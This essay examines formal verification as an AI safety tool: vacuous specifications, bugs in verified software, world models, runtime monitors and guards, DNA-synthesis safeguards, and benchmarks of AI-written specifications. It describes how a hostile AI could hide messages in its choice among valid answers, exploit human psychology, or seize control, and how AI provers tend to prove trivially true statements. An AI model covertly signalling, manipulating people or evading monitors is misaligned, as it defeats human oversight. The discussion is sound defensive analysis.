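Xena gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of problem sets used to test AI provers, describes theorems whose conditions contradict each other. A theorem about every number that is both below 0 and above 0 is true whatever it concludes, because no such number exists. Similarly, every kernel would accept a proof that a reactor shuts down whenever its temperature is both below 100 and above 200 degrees, but the proof would give no assurance that the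 reactor is safe.

The search for proofs makes this problem worse, even if the AI isn't hostile, because an AI is most likely to prove the statements that are too easy. Suppose people give an AI 1,000 hard problems, and mistakes make 20 of the formal versions trivially true. If the AI proves all 20 of those and a tenth of the other 980, it returns 118 valid proofs. Then 17% of its proofs are of the wrong statement, although only 2% of the problems were misstated.

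Reading the statement is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem but much harder when the statement depends on long definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in a library that AI wrote. Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He thought the AI's success in proving the statement was the best evidence that the statement was right.

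That inference is reasonable for the classification, since an error in the list would probably make the theorem false. It works badly for safety, because a specification that omits a kind of harm is weaker than the intended one and so easier to prove. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the specification is complete.

A written explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because the formal proof may not follow it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof it is supposed to verify. A Lean theorem can be trusted without the written argument, as long as its statement is right. But people who read only the prose would be relying on an argument that no machine has checked.

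Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. People can still agree on what a particular specification means, just as they can prove that some programs halt.

No proper survey compares how common such mismatches are with how common kernel exploits are, but a small audit is suggestive. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on 26 Lean files behind a website that AI agents write. The agents put Xena's four questions to their own work. Six kernels had accepted every file, yet the agents corrected 13 statements on the site's pages that claimed more than the files proved, and listed 20 further discrepancies to deal with later. In most of those 20, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page described the real thing that the definition was meant to represent. Running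 more kernels would not have caught these errors.

### Where verified software still fails

Bugs in verified software follow a similar pattern. In CompCert, random testing found errors only in the parts without proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar experiment from April 2026 on lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and verified. The experimenter removed all the theorems and documentation before asking Claude to attack the code, so that Claude wouldn't find out it was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the programs more than 105 million times.

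They found no memory errors in the verified code. The buffer overflow was in Lean's runtime, where a calculation of how much memory to reserve could wrap round to a small number, the same kind of mistake as in the 8-bit spending limit. The bug affected other Lean programs too, because they all rely on that runtime.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of archive files. The header of a small file could give an enormous size for the data inside, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. An ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the size of the file. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip, so the bug didn't contradict any theorem.

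A hundred million runs without a memory error is good evidence that the proofs worked, although this kind of fuzzing mostly detects crashes and would miss many other faults. Both bugs were as useful to an attacker as bugs in the verified code would have been. A user who wants to know whether a "verified" program is safe therefore needs to know which parts have proofs, and somebody has to test the rest.

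### Messages hidden in valid answers

A hostile AI could also satisfy the checker while passing on information through its choice among valid solutions. If 1,024 programs meet a specification, picking one of them can convey a 10-bit message to another AI, and the checker would accept any of them. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI could then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where this requirement is too strict, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can convey.

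Uniqueness will often be too strict for software, because many programs can do the same job. Designers could ask for the shortest valid program, but proving that no shorter one works may be far harder than proving that the program is correct.

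## Can a proof say anything about the physical world?

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a description of a machine, but not that the description is accurate. Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique centres on this limit. He argued that proofs work on systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. He also argued that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use it.

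One of Dickson's examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool called PropCheck, which he describes as guaranteeing that the onboard software had no internal bugs. Nobody had a proof about the descent or what would happen if a transistor failed. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

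Hupcey and Campbell report in *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* that the engineers used PropCheck on the design of a circuit, not on software as Dickson says. The circuit was part of a navigation system that compared live pictures of the ground with stored ones so that the lander could correct its course. Campbell works for Siemens, which sells PropCheck, and the article's title overstates what the tool did. The correction doesn't undermine Dickson's argument, because a correct circuit can still receive a blurred picture.

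But another check on the same circuit did concern physics. Parts of the circuit ran on separate clocks. If one part reads a signal while another is changing it, the voltage can settle unpredictably at 0 or 1. Hupcey and Campbell report that the engineers added logic to stop such values from spreading. A verifier can allow both values and prove that the circuit works either way, so it needs no theory of how the voltage settles. Supporters of formal methods hope to treat much larger parts of the world in the same way.

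Dickson's other arguments rest on how large the models would have to be. In 2022 researchers simulated a simplified cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate the starting state of a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion terabytes. For misinformation from a chatbot, it isn't clear whose mind the model should include, since anybody might read the reply. Dickson concluded that people will, at best, get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

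### Guaranteed safe AI

Dickson was criticising both Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. The 2024 paper's 17 authors include Omohundro, Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Goldhaber and Omohundro's post *Provably Safe AI* treats the 2023 proposal as one of the guaranteed safe AI approaches.

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically what would happen after any output from the AI. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the output against both and produces a quantitative guarantee. This guarantee is about what happens in the world after the output, whereas the theorem that comes with proof-carrying code is about what a program does. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the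 world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

They grade each part on its own scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A pool of people judges the system | Ad hoc tests |
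| 2 | A learned model, tested against models people have made | Plain language that an opaque AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Limited properties, written by hand in a formal language | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside the system |
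| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | Written by AI from parts that people have audited | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Comprehensive properties, written by hand | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
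| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, since people can rely on the proof checker. But a high level in one column can't make up for a low one in another. A level 9 bound calculated inside a level 1 simulator is reliable only as a statement about the simulator. The spending limit, by contrast, needs no world model, because the recorded total stays within the limit whatever happens outside the program.

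Proving most interesting properties requires a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to combine strong models of its sensors with weaker models of the people around it.

### Sound but not exact

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper, answered Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that a model is never a perfect copy of the world, but argues that it only needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do.

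Suppose a tank overflows if it holds more than 1,000 litres, and between 20 and 50 litres flow in each minute. Nobody knows what determines the rate, which may change from second to second. If the tank holds 400 litres and nothing drains out, then after 10 minutes it holds at least 400 + 10 × 20 = 600 litres and at most 400 + 10 × 50 = 900. So it can't overflow in that time. The same argument works for up to 12 minutes, since 400 + 12 × 50 = 1,000.

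The model doesn't include rain, pipes or pumps upstream, and it doesn't need an exact starting level. If the gauge could be wrong by 10 litres, the proof starts from 410 litres, and the guarantee lasts 11 minutes instead of 12. This is a good answer to Dickson's point about initial conditions, because a model needs exact data to predict the exact level but not to put a limit on it.

However, a model based on rough knowledge may be too imprecise to prove that a system is safe. If engineers know only that the inflow is between 0 and 700 litres a minute, the model is still sound, but they can't use it to rule out an overflow in the first minute. Zac Hatfield-Dodds expects sound models to usually have this problem. In a reply to Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that people could find sound approximations that were not vacuous.

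People are hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing a person by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. A world model for a self-driving car might let a pedestrian run in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. If the car needs 2 seconds to stop, she could be anywhere within 6 metres of where she started. At twice the car's speed, stopping takes about 4 seconds and the distance grows to 12 metres, enough on most city streets to put her well into the car's lane. A car that met this requirement would be safe, but it would have to drive very slowly past every pedestrian.

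Better abstractions reduce this problem. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but three extra springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that this abstraction has no certified limit on its error. The robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but a proof needs a sound model, and usefulness doesn't guarantee soundness.

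### Probabilities and short horizons

Dickson read the proposals as promising failure rates of 0%. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and mere estimates. Some proofs show that something never happens, such as two subsystems operating at once. Others put an upper limit on the chance of a bad event, such as a 1% chance that a component exceeds 15°C. A weaker kind shows only that an estimate would converge on a correct bound if the computation ran long enough.

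She is right about the 2024 paper, whose definition includes all three. Dickson has a better case against the 2023 paper, which hardly mentions probability and says an AI cannot do what is provably impossible. He also replied that nobody would be interested in a DNA machine with a 1% chance of making a pathogen. That is true, but many people would be interested in one proved to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance.

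The model itself may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the inflow to the tank has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its range in any minute. A guarantee for 10 minutes then holds with probability at least 99.999%, but for a year (525,600 minutes) the lower bound falls to about 59%.

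Short-term guarantees can still be useful if people keep renewing them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Each new check starts from fresh measurements, so uncertainty about the tank's level doesn't accumulate, but the total chance of a burst pipe still rises with each period.

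The formula also needs a value for ε, which must come from evidence. Records of past inflows can supply that value for accidents but not for sabotage, so a bound meant to hold against a hostile AI requires limits on what the AI can reach.

### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor checks whether a system's sensor readings are consistent with the world model. If they aren't, the monitor hands control to a simpler, more cautious backup. In black-box simplex, an architecture Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system, not that the advanced controller always behaves safely.

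Suppose an AI runs the tank's outlet pump. The backup is an emergency drain that removes 60 litres a minute but takes two minutes to open. Up to 100 litres can flow in while it opens, so the tank is recoverable as long as it holds no more than 900 litres. A small program then applies this rule every minute:

1. Read the level and add 50 litres, the most that could flow in over the next minute.
2. If the result is at most 900, let the AI keep control for another minute.
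3. Otherwise, start opening the drain and disconnect the AI.

If the tank starts with no more than 900 litres, then by induction it never holds more than that while the AI is in control. After the switch, the level peaks at no more than 1,000 litres, then falls by at least 10 litres a minute. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its actions, so it holds even if the AI is an enormous neural network or is trying to flood the building, as long as it can't tamper with the gauge, the drain or the inlet.

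Guaranteed safe AI avoids the difficulty of proving things about large networks, since Ammann says it doesn't try to prove anything about the weights of large models. Some world models might contain small networks, and learned certificates can help with those.

The backup also relies on assumptions. Suppose a pipe bursts and 80 litres a minute flow in when the tank holds 400. After a minute the monitor detects a rise of 80 litres, which the model rules out, and starts to open the drain. When the drain is open, the tank holds 640 litres and the level rises by only 20 litres a minute, so people have another 18 minutes to close the inlet. If the tank had held 850 litres when the pipe burst, it would have overflowed before the drain opened, even though the monitor worked perfectly.

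Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but finds it strange to pair it with a claimed guarantee. In his comment on Ammann's post, he wrote that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" He overlooks that the guarantee is conditional. The theorem about the tank holds if the inflow stays within its range, and the monitor checks that it does. But he has a point about the name. One researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI wrote in the same discussion that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the approach is just one imperfect layer of protection among several.

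Some systems also have no safe state to fall back to. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. A car can still pull over, but nobody can recall a virus after its release or a secret after its publication. Preventing such harms depends on which actions the verifier allows in the first place.

Engineers had moved towards runtime checks before the debate about advanced AI. Chien (2022), writing about spacecraft software, says that formal methods have seen limited use because specifications are hard to elicit, constraints on time and resources are hard to express, and the work takes a lot of expertise. Chien suggests extending formal methods into systems that check themselves while they run. As an example of what software has done for spaceflight, Chien cites Apollo's guidance computer, which helped astronauts land on the Moon although a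 radar switch was in the wrong position.

### Guards that trust the AI as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from decades of work on railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. Such critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish this, because it would take about three billion trials without a failure. Engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can have this understanding of an AI whose behaviour comes from training, so they consider it infeasible to show that the AI itself is free of faults. They mention guaranteed safe AI in one sentence and call it "speculative".

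They would instead surround the AI with guards, which monitor its behaviour and intervene when it leaves acceptable limits. A guard may contain some AI, but then a simpler guard monitors it, and so on down to conventional components that engineers fully understand. The tank's level check is a guard of this kind. In practice, this view is closer to guaranteed safe AI than the word "speculative" suggests, because black-box simplex also doesn't assume that the AI will behave well.

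Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that both approaches need a reliable way to perceive the world. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, which is hard without machine learning. If the tank's gauge were a neural network processing a photograph, the proof would start from whatever number the network produced. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different methods of perception together. As with several proof checkers, this helps less if the methods share a weakness. Thick fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at once, so someone has to measure how often they fail together.

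They add that many disasters happen even though every component does what its designers required. Their examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2008 banking collapse, and they trace such failures to engineers who drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. A world model also has a boundary, so the proof about the tank would still be valid if the emergency drain emptied into a basement outside the model that was full of electrical equipment.

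Bloomfield and Rushby rely on resilience, the ability to recover from a failure and learn from it, to deal with consequences that people can't foresee. They accept that this doesn't directly suit irreversible or existential harms, for which they advise watching for near misses and imposing controls early. That advice is sensible but falls far short of assurance.

### Is known physics enough?

Omohundro rejected Dickson's premise about physics, replying that people do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. Omohundro said the theories have been tested at energies up to 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond has less than 10. Dalrymple and colleagues argue similarly that quantum gravity is irrelevant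 to present AI systems. They would have the specification require that nothing move the system outside the range where the theories hold.

A commenter offered to bet that some everyday experience depends on physics that nobody yet understands. His more important objection was that nobody can calculate everyday events from the fundamental equations. Engineers use one set of approximations for optical fibre and another for friction, fit many of them to measurements, and build in wide margins for whatever they have missed. He doubted that someone who knew only quantum field theory could predict the exotic kinds of ice that form under pressure. Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulations, replied that a big enough computer could derive the freezing point of water from the known laws, though he said he probably agreed with the sceptics about formal verification.

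The success of known physics is good evidence that no undiscovered force will spoil a guarantee about a pump or a chip, but not that an engineer's simplified model of the pump follows soundly from the laws, which a level 4 world model requires. Omohundro himself gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells over and over until nearby bits flip. This is consistent with the laws of physics but not with the simplified model in which a bit keeps its value until a program changes it.

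Bridges are his example of models that work. He pointed out that the world has about five million of them, that many have lasted for centuries, and that engineers design them with precise rules. An AI could state those rules formally and prove that a new design obeys them. Historical failure rates partly support his example. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

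A critic answered that the rules work because designers want the bridge to stand, and that somebody who wanted it to fall could look for a design that satisfied every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said people therefore needed stronger models and proofs against every attack available to a given class of adversary. The need for such proofs doesn't mean that anyone can produce them for structures made of steel and concrete.

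Omohundro also raised the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024, when a container ship lost power and struck a pier, killing six people. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof would be trivial in a circuit diagram, where a power source never fails, and impossible at the level of fundamental physics. Omohundro answered that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but they can bound how often failures happen and show that a design limits the damage. A proof that the pier withstands any ship below a certain weight and speed would have been more useful than any proof about the ship's generator, and it would have needed a much simpler model.

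Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI could seize control only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier needs a model that covers every route to seizing control, while an attacker only needs to understand one route well enough to use it and can correct mistakes along the way.

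### DNA synthesis as a test case

Machines that make DNA to order are cheap, and Omohundro complained that anybody can buy one and synthesise anything. In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Critics took this to mean a proof that the DNA would be harmless to people. Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do is to simulate it together with a whole human body for years. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said this was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He noted that biologists don't know what roughly 40% of human RNA does, and that the calculations would need quantum chemistry.

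Ammann replied that guaranteeing a virus won't infect people only requires showing that it can't get into their cells, not predicting how often a patient will cough. She proposes modelling each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless. A virus with 30 proteins and a list of 3,000 human ones would give 90,000 pairs to model, a far smaller task than simulating 36 trillion cells.

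The proposal has the right form for a sound overapproximation, since it would forbid every virus that can enter a human cell, including many that do no harm. Ammann acknowledges that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, which use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. It would also rule out vaccines made from weakened viruses.

It is less clear that the bound is sound. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model with only the proteins would miss them. HIV normally has to bind to two different human proteins in turn, so a check of one pair at a time could miss it unless any strong binding counted as dangerous. The dengue virus can enter some cells with the help of the patient's own antibodies, which are not part of the membrane. Biologists could add each of these routes to the model, but they know about them from decades of experiments and could not have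 used a proof to discover that the list was incomplete.

Other dangers lie outside the bound. DNA can code for a toxin, or for genes that make a bacterium more dangerous without letting it enter cells. A virus could destroy crops without infecting people. The proof would cover the sequence that the machine makes, but not the virus's mutated descendants. It would also require a proved limit on how strongly each pair of proteins interacts, but prediction software normally gives a best guess.

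Ammann presents the test as the start of a larger "civilisational immune system". The system would flag DNA fragments that might help something enter cells, then search for an antibody to neutralise each one. Machines would make a flagged fragment only if the search found an antibody. Clinics would be able to produce the antibodies, and large-scale genetic monitoring would look for the threats in circulation. The system would allow useful sequences that the entry test alone forbids. Ammann says it is beyond current capabilities and offers it partly as an illustration.

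In a comment on the same post, Omohundro described a much simpler plan, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would refuse anything else. He wrote that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" to determine automatically which sequences are safe. The critics' reading was still fair, because the 2024 paper he co-wrote includes an example in which an AI verifies that a sequence's risk is below a set bound. The paper also mentions machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens, so the debate involved four different proposals.

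| What the machine enforces | What the proof needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no sequence on a list of known pathogens | Comparison of sequences | New or altered pathogens are not on the list |
| It makes only sequences that a board has approved | Comparison of sequences, and control of the list | The board can be wrong, and new research has to wait |
| It makes nothing that could help a virus enter human cells | Sound limits on how molecules interact | It forbids some medicines and misses other kinds of harm |
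| It makes nothing that would harm a person | A model of the human body | Nobody knows how to build the model |

An approved list is the most practical of these, because the theorem doesn't have to include any biology. A sequence of 200 DNA letters has 4²⁰⁰ possible forms, about 10¹²⁰, and the machine would refuse nearly all of them. Short fragments can be harmless alone but dangerous when joined, so the board would have to consider combinations too. Experts would still have to make the difficult scientific judgement, but they would make it in advance instead of a verifier making it on demand. The proof ensures that nobody can bypass their decision, provided that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes.

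### What has worked on real machines

Formal methods have already produced results for some physical systems, under narrow assumptions. In 2015 researchers verified part of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions and that US aviation authorities have since adopted. Their proof assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults. The 2026 results on drone stability came from a simulated drone. DARPA's helicopter did fly, but the proofs covered its software, not its flight. None of these projects demonstrated the whole architecture, with an untrusted AI, a sound world model and a proved bound on physical harm.

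Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" in early 2025 and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair less than a year after the paper appeared, and pointed to projects funded by ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme. By the end of the programme, ARIA aims to have a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, showing that an AI controller or decision-support tool can improve both performance and robustness. Success would refute the charge of vaporware, but it would provide little evidence about domains with worse models.

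Ammann herself limits the approach to domains that scientists understand well and in which small differences don't quickly grow into large ones. She lists electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes as good candidates, and rules out safe chatbots because natural language is too open. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed domains like these to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that securing a power grid makes a rogue AI less dangerous, and that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage.

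A proof would also have to account for the people who talk to the AI. Ammann describes the approach as suited to systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked her how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested one based on her idea of limiting how much information an AI's answers can carry, which would assume that no message shorter than *N* bits can manipulate a person and then count the bits. Nobody knows a safe value of *N*. He added that an AI might leak more information through how long it takes to answer, and that a person could probably withstand more bits over a year than in a minute.

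## Can safety be written down precisely enough to prove?

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof that the program meets the specification.

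The author could add that the output must be as long as the input, but a program given 3, 1, 2, 1 may then return 0, 0, 0, 0. If the author also requires both lists to contain the same values, the program may return 1, 2, 3, 3. Requiring each value to occur as many times in the output as in the input leaves 1, 1, 2, 3 as the only possible answer.

A proof checker doesn't help with these repairs. Somebody has to imagine each bad program and write a condition that excludes it. Sorting is an unusually easy case because the person writing the specification can prove that no more conditions on the output are needed, since exactly one list meets the final specification for each input. But that specification covers only the output, so a program could satisfy it while taking a century to run or sending a copy of the list to a stranger.

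Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, and no item to appear twice. But it didn't require the result to include the shared elements, so an empty result always satisfied it. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong", but an automated test found the gap.

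### From memory addresses to honesty

A property is easy to specify when its terms already have exact meanings in a computer or a physical model. The table lists properties from easiest to hardest to specify.

| Property | What a specification could require | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety and access control | Every write stays within the program's own memory; nobody gets in without valid credentials | Who should hold credentials |
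| Resource limits | Memory, running time and spending never exceed fixed totals | The totals |
| Staying within a region of states | A tank never holds more than 1,000 litres | Which states are dangerous, and how to measure them |
| Recognising a pedestrian | The answer is "yes" exactly when an image shows a pedestrian | What "shows a pedestrian" means in terms of pixels |
| Not deceiving or manipulating people | No agreed wording | Almost everything |

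Most of the limits Omohundro proposed for early AI systems belong in the first two rows, while the certificates researchers have proved for simulated drones belong in the third.

The fourth row poses a different difficulty. Nobody can write a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one, which is why cars use neural networks for the job. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry treat perception as a task that resists formal specification, and suggest starting from the whole system instead. A car's specification can require it to keep a minimum distance from every obstacle, since distances and speeds are ordinary quantities in a model. Engineers can then work out what the perception component must do. If the car needs 30 metres to stop, for instance, the network must detect obstacles at least that far away.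 Nobody has to define a pedestrian, but only measurement can establish whether the network detects real people at 30 metres.

Deception has no convenient physical quantity that could stand in for it. A rule could forbid an AI to state anything false, but this would forbid honest mistakes and permit misleading truths, such as telling a buyer that a car passed its inspection without adding that this was ten years ago. A rule against leaving the user with a false belief would require the verifier to model what each user will conclude, and would also forbid a teacher's simplifications. A rule against only intentional deception would require a formal definition of intention in a neural network. These revisions resemble the repairs to the sorting specification, except that nobody knows how to prove that no more are needed.

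The properties AI safety needs most depend on how an AI would do harm. Those in the first two rows would provide much of the protection needed against an AI that breaks into computers. But the last row includes protection against an AI that persuades people to help it, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a requirement for proof-carrying AGI, that it never lie. A proof about an advanced AI's own conduct would therefore need the properties that people are worst at stating precisely.

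### Harm to everything else

A self-described proponent of proof-carrying code, commenting on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, still thought the safety proposals were wildly unrealistic. The commenter accepted that a C program could carry a proof that it has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. They thought that with better tools it might even carry a proof that it meets a complete specification of its behaviour.

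To prove that the program is harmless to everything else, its author would have to describe every system it might reach and every way each one can fail. For example, an old database server on the internet might have an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests would trigger, and the proof would have to show that the program never sends that series. A rule that the program must never affect anything outside itself would avoid this problem, but it would also make the program useless. The commenter added that software is the easy case, because people can reproduce a server's behaviour bit for bit, whereas synthetic DNA might harm a human body, which they can't reproduce that exactly.

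Omohundro's focus on infrastructure answers part of this objection, because the proof is then about the system that might be attacked, not the program that might attack it. If a server provably withstands every possible series of requests, nobody has to examine the programs that send them. The seL4 proof works this way, since its model lets user programs do anything. People would specify safety once for each system they want to protect, instead of specifying harmlessness for every possible attacker. This works only for things that engineers can redesign, which excludes immune systems and human judgement, and old servers stay exposed until somebody replaces them.

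Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a safety specification that does not try to capture everything people value. It would define which states a system may enter, more cautiously than people's actual preferences require. A separate specification would cover how well the system performs its task. The verifier would then have to show that the system reaches its goal while avoiding the forbidden states.

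Listing permitted actions is more cautious than listing forbidden ones, because forgetting a harmless action only inconveniences a user, who can ask for an amendment, while forgetting a harmful one may get somebody hurt. In the database example, the rule might let the program contact only listed servers and send them only a few kinds of request. The objection still partly applies, because a series of permitted requests could be the one that triggers the bug, so the rule also needs evidence about the listed servers to support it.

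Ammann would also write a separate specification for each context. A power grid controller needs limits on voltage, frequency and the load on each line, but no general definition of harm. In her 2026 plan for ARIA, she gives the example of capping the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Under such a rule, harm that a storm would have caused anyway would not count against the controller. Somebody would still have to list the harmful outcomes, which grid engineers know from long experience.

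This approach has a narrow scope. It excludes chatbots, for which Ammann concedes that specifying safety formally "seems intractable". She also considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large population. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only where they could verify its answers. Ammann thinks more domains qualify than one might expect, but excluding chatbots leaves out a great deal, since people mostly give AI systems instructions and get answers in ordinary language.

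Ammann points out that most other approaches to AI safety also have a gap between what people intend and what they specify. That is true, so the gap is no reason to prefer those approaches. But it weakens the claim that a proof provides a kind of assurance the others lack, because a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, which may not match what people intend. She expects AI to help improve specifications by finding omissions and contradictions.

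### When AI writes the specification

During 2026 several groups concluded that specification was becoming the bottleneck as proofs became easier to produce. Lahiri argued in March that the central difficulty is validating specifications, since only users know what they want. In a plan published in May, Ammann observed that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In September Tolmach and Klaus gave the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no program can block the others. They also have to decide whether the machine may run out of memory.

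All these people work on specification or verification, so their agreement alone would be weak evidence. AI models also still find proofs difficult. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 70 statements about the designs of 12 real systems, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31. But direct measurements of AI-written specifications support the claim that these specifications are a serious weakness.

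In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 programming contest problems. They tested the specifications on the contests' official tests and on inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid case and rejected every invalid one. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, and the other frontier models on 51% to 58%. Models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code. In a typical mistake, which the paper illustrates with a simple search task, the specification allows the program to return any position where a number occurs, although the user asked for the first.

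Contest problems are short and carefully worded, unlike most requests for software. *SWE-Proof* (2026), by Ma, Mikek and colleagues, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. The model solved 85% of them unaided and 95% when the researchers supplied a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than it had unaided. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

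Specifications as empty as "the output is in order" seem to be rare, at least in the crudest sense. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written programs that a verifier had accepted as meeting their AI-written specifications. About 1.5% of the specifications were provably vacuous, meaning that they ruled out every input or allowed every output, but only 42.3% passed all three of the paper's checks. One program was meant to return the shortest list in a collection. Its specification fixed the length of the answer but did not require the answer to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would have allowed [9].

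The 42.3% is not a reliable measure of the share of specifications that are right. More than half of the flagged cases rested only on failed attempts to prove that the specification matched a reference, which is weaker evidence than a counterexample. Reviewers also marked 36 of the 61 suspicious references they examined as possibly defective. Most of the models were old ones, such as GPT-4o.

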